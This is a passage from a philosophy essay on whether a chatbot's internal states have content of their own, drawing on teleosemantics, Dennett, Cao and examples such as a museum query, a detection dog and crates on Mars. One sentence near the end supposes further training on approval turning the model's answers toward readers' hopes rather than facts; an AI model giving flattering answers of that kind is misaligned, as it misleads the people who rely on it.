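Cojocariu denies that a good causal chain is enough for reference. A camera uses light from a cat to produce a photograph that faithfully preserves the layout and colours of the scene, as it was designed to do. Yet Cojocariu claims that no one would say the photograph refers to the cat. This seems hasty, because people do say that a photograph is of a particular cat. But a photograph may be neither true nor false until someone uses it to show, say, that the cat was in the garden on Tuesday. *m* differs from the photograph in that the later layers use it and training kept it because it matched museums' hours.

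The sentence *s* depends on people in a different way from *m*. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* points out that English expressions get their standing meanings only from conventions. "Awful" and "bully" have changed their meanings. If English speakers agreed tonight to swap the words "open" and "closed", the words in *s* would acquire the opposite truth condition. The agreement wouldn't change *m* or the reason training kept it, so *m* could still be about the museum's being open. The chatbot would then need retraining to express *m* in the right words.

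### Removing the users and moving the model

If *m* has content only while people interpret it, it should lose that content when they stop. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad thought the symbols in older AI programs had no meaning without an interpreter. Suppose everyone stops using the chatbot tonight, but a forgotten program keeps sending it Ana's question. *m* still occurs and still produces *s*, which nobody reads. On Millikan's or Shea's theory, *m* is still false if the museum is closed on Mondays, because the history that gave it its function hasn't changed.

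This test can't prove that the content of *m* isn't derived. If someone abandons a car with its engine running, the fuel gauge will eventually point to empty, and it is natural to say that the reading is correct. The purpose people gave the gauge seems to outlast their use of it. So we also need to test what happens when the users stay but their needs change, as in Dennett's example of Panama.

Cojocariu's example of settlers on Mars provides such a test. Gravity there is 38% as strong as on Earth, so the settlers begin to use "heavy" and "light" differently, but the chatbot they brought keeps using the words as people do on Earth. It also writes weather forecasts about rain, although the settlers have dust storms instead.

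Suppose the developer had trained this chatbot on reports from warehouse workers on Earth, who wanted to know which crates they could lift alone. Their limit was 25 kg, so the chatbot learned to call anything above that "heavy". Call the internal state behind this answer *h*. On Mars, one person can lift about 66 kg, but a moving crate is no easier to stop, because its mass is the same. The settlers find that one person often can't stop a crate of more than 25 kg, so they begin to treat "heavy" as a warning that stopping the crate takes two people.

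| Crate | Chatbot's answer | Can one person lift it on Mars? | Can one person stop it on Mars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | Light | Yes | Yes |
| 50 kg | Heavy | Yes | No |
| 80 kg | Heavy | No | No |

The theories disagree about the 50 kg crate. If *h* is like the coin detector's state Q, its content changed when the settlers put it to a new use. It now means that the crate takes two people to stop, which is true. If *h* is like the dog's state, it still means that the crate is too heavy for one person to lift, which is false even though the settlers benefit from *h*.

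If the developer later retrained the chatbot on the settlers' reports, or kept it in service because of them, *h* could acquire the new content on either view. Until then, the comparison with the dog seems better. The settlers have changed how they use the answer, but not the chatbot or why it gives that answer. The old content also explains why the chatbot is wrong about lifting the 50 kg crate. Its training fitted it to a planet with stronger gravity.

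### Does success have to matter to the model?

The abstract of the talk *Does anything matter to an LLM?* argues that a system's states can have meaning only if success and failure matter to that system: "meaning requires the possibility of things mattering". The programme of a December 2024 workshop, AIH Lab's *The Linguistic and Cognitive Capacities of LLMs* (2024), lists the speaker as Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford University. According to Cao, a naturalistic theory of meaning, which explains meaning in terms of ordinary natural facts, needs a difference between success and failure. Cognitive science finds this difference in agents that can evaluate their own actions as successes or failures. To find out whether a language model means what it writes, Cao argues, we should therefore ask whether it cares about the consequences.

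Cao had defended a related requirement in a 2012 paper, *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain*, which argues that the receiver of a signal must be able to use it to gain rewards from its environment and must have some flexibility in how it responds. A single neuron hardly meets these conditions, so Cao concludes that representing the outside world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism. The later layers of a chatbot seem to have the same problem, since they turn *m* into words but gain nothing when Ana sees the paintings. In slides for a 2022 workshop, *What are representations for?*, Cao lists carrying information for a user as one role that might make something a representation, and the obvious user here is Ana.

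Cojocariu makes a similar demand in objecting that a chatbot borrows its connection to the world from its raters. Cojocariu adds that language models are the first systems in which the learner is separate from whatever sets its standard of success. But the two are already partly separate in the case of the detection dog, since the handler's needs determine when the dog gets the ball.

The dog also shows that content needn't match what the learner cares about. It wants the ball and has no interest in bombs, but its state is about explosives because their presence explains why sitting down got it the ball. So even if learning requires an interest of some kind, a chatbot wouldn't have to care about museums for *m* to be about a museum.

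It is harder to settle whether the model must care about anything at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't mention caring in their two conditions, which are information and a history of selection. A numerical reward plays the same role in a chatbot's training as the ball does in the dog's. Cao could reply that the ball changes the dog's behaviour because the dog wants it, whereas the reward changes the chatbot's weights because developers wrote an algorithm that uses it.

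The honeybee case gives Coelho Mollo and Millière some support. Workers usually leave no offspring, so the past benefits that explain their dance went mainly to the colony. It seems unnecessary to look for a personal benefit to each dancer before deciding that its dance is about nectar, which suggests that a signal can have content even if success doesn't matter to the individual that produced it. But the dancer is part of a colony that can starve, and nothing comparable happens to a chatbot when Ana finds a locked door.

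If feedback alone is enough for content, content may be very common. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks about a PID controller, a simple device that can hold an oven at a set temperature by repeatedly correcting the error. Engineers tune it until it works, so its internal states, like a chatbot's, are there because they guide successful behaviour. A defender of the feedback view could accept that the controller has a state about the oven's temperature, which isn't absurd, since having such a state doesn't require a mind. But then the claim that *m* has content of its own is modest and gives us little reason to compare the chatbot with Dora.

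Dennett would reject the contrast between derived content and content of one's own. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* applies the lesson of the coin detector to people. Dennett compares us to a robot built to protect its owner's interests, because natural selection built us as machines for preserving our genes. He thinks no deeper fact fixes what our thoughts mean. If all content is derived, it's no objection to *m* that its content is derived too.

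Dennett's view also implies that some questions about content have no answer. Suppose a tribe has a word, "glug", for an explosive gas in its marshes, and all the gas they have met has been methane. If we show them acetylene and they call it glug, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about whether they have made a mistake. The same could be true of *h*. On Earth, every crate over 25 kg was also too heavy for one person to lift, so the workers' reports couldn't separate the two conditions. If *h* meant only that the crate was over 25 kg, it would be true of the 50 kg crate on Mars. Millikan could reply that the workers' success depended on which crates they could lift, and that mass mattered only because it made crates harder to lift. Dennett would probably say that this reply chooses an interpretation rather than discovering a deeper fact. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, a later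 reply to critics, Dennett (1993) holds that no system tracks meanings perfectly and that some only come closer than others.

Even if Dennett is right, the gauge differs from the dog, because the mechanic can give the pointer a new content just by reading it differently, while the handler has to retrain the dog. Natural selection doesn't interpret anyone's thoughts, so content that comes from selection isn't derived in the way the gauge's content is. If earlier readers' success shaped *m*, *m* is like the dog's state in this respect. But that doesn't answer Cao, because a chatbot could have this history and still have no interests.

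### The model and its readers as one system

We might look for the missing interests in a larger system. Ana, unlike the chatbot, has something to lose if the museum is closed. Together they have a state that tracks opening hours, a way of getting to the museum, and an interest in finding it open. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a related question about AI systems that combine a model with memory and tools. The content could belong to the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or an extended loop of tool use. They suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories. Counting Ana as a component would extend this idea from software to a person.

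Parts of a system can have content even if the interests belong to the whole system. The signal in a frog's visual system is about food, but only the frog as a whole goes hungry. Similarly, *m* could be about the museum even though only Ana has a stake in the visit.

Being part of a system with Ana isn't enough to give a thing content of its own, however. If she puts a tick beside "Monday" in her notebook to remind herself that the museum is open, the tick helps to guide someone with interests. But if she decided that ticks meant "closed", it would mean that the museum was closed, so its content is derived, like the gauge's. Being part of such a system therefore can't replace the history that *m* needs.

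It also matters which readers the system includes. If Ana and the chatbot form one system and Ben and the chatbot form another, the same *m* belongs to both. Ben reverses the chatbot's answers, so *m* might mean "open" in Ana's system and "closed" in his. That would bring back the problem of *m* having different truth conditions for different readers.

A better candidate is the group that produced the relevant history: the model, its developer, and the earlier readers whose reports shaped the model. Readers went to museums, the developer trained the model on their reports, and later readers received better answers. Because they all belong to one history, *m* can have one truth condition. The group is a little like a bee colony, and Ana is like a young bee following its first dance, because she benefits from a practice that others' success has shaped.

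Unlike a colony, this group can easily break up. If the developer stopped collecting reports because it earned more from answers that people like, further training on approval could replace *m* with a state that tracks readers' hopes.

On this proposal, *m* still carries the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a theory of content for neural networks should identify the states that carry content, explain how those states can be wrong, and help predict what happens when researchers change them. The larger system doesn't replace *m* in these roles. To find out why readers keep arriving on the wrong day, researchers would have to look at *m*, or at whatever state drives the answers.

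But the content of *m* might then depend on the model's place in the group. Someone might copy the trained weights onto a computer and forget about it, leaving a program running that sends the copy Ana's question every night. If history is enough for content, *m* is false in this copy whenever the museum is closed on Mondays. If content also requires a system with something at stake, *m* may have no content in the copy until someone acts on the answers.
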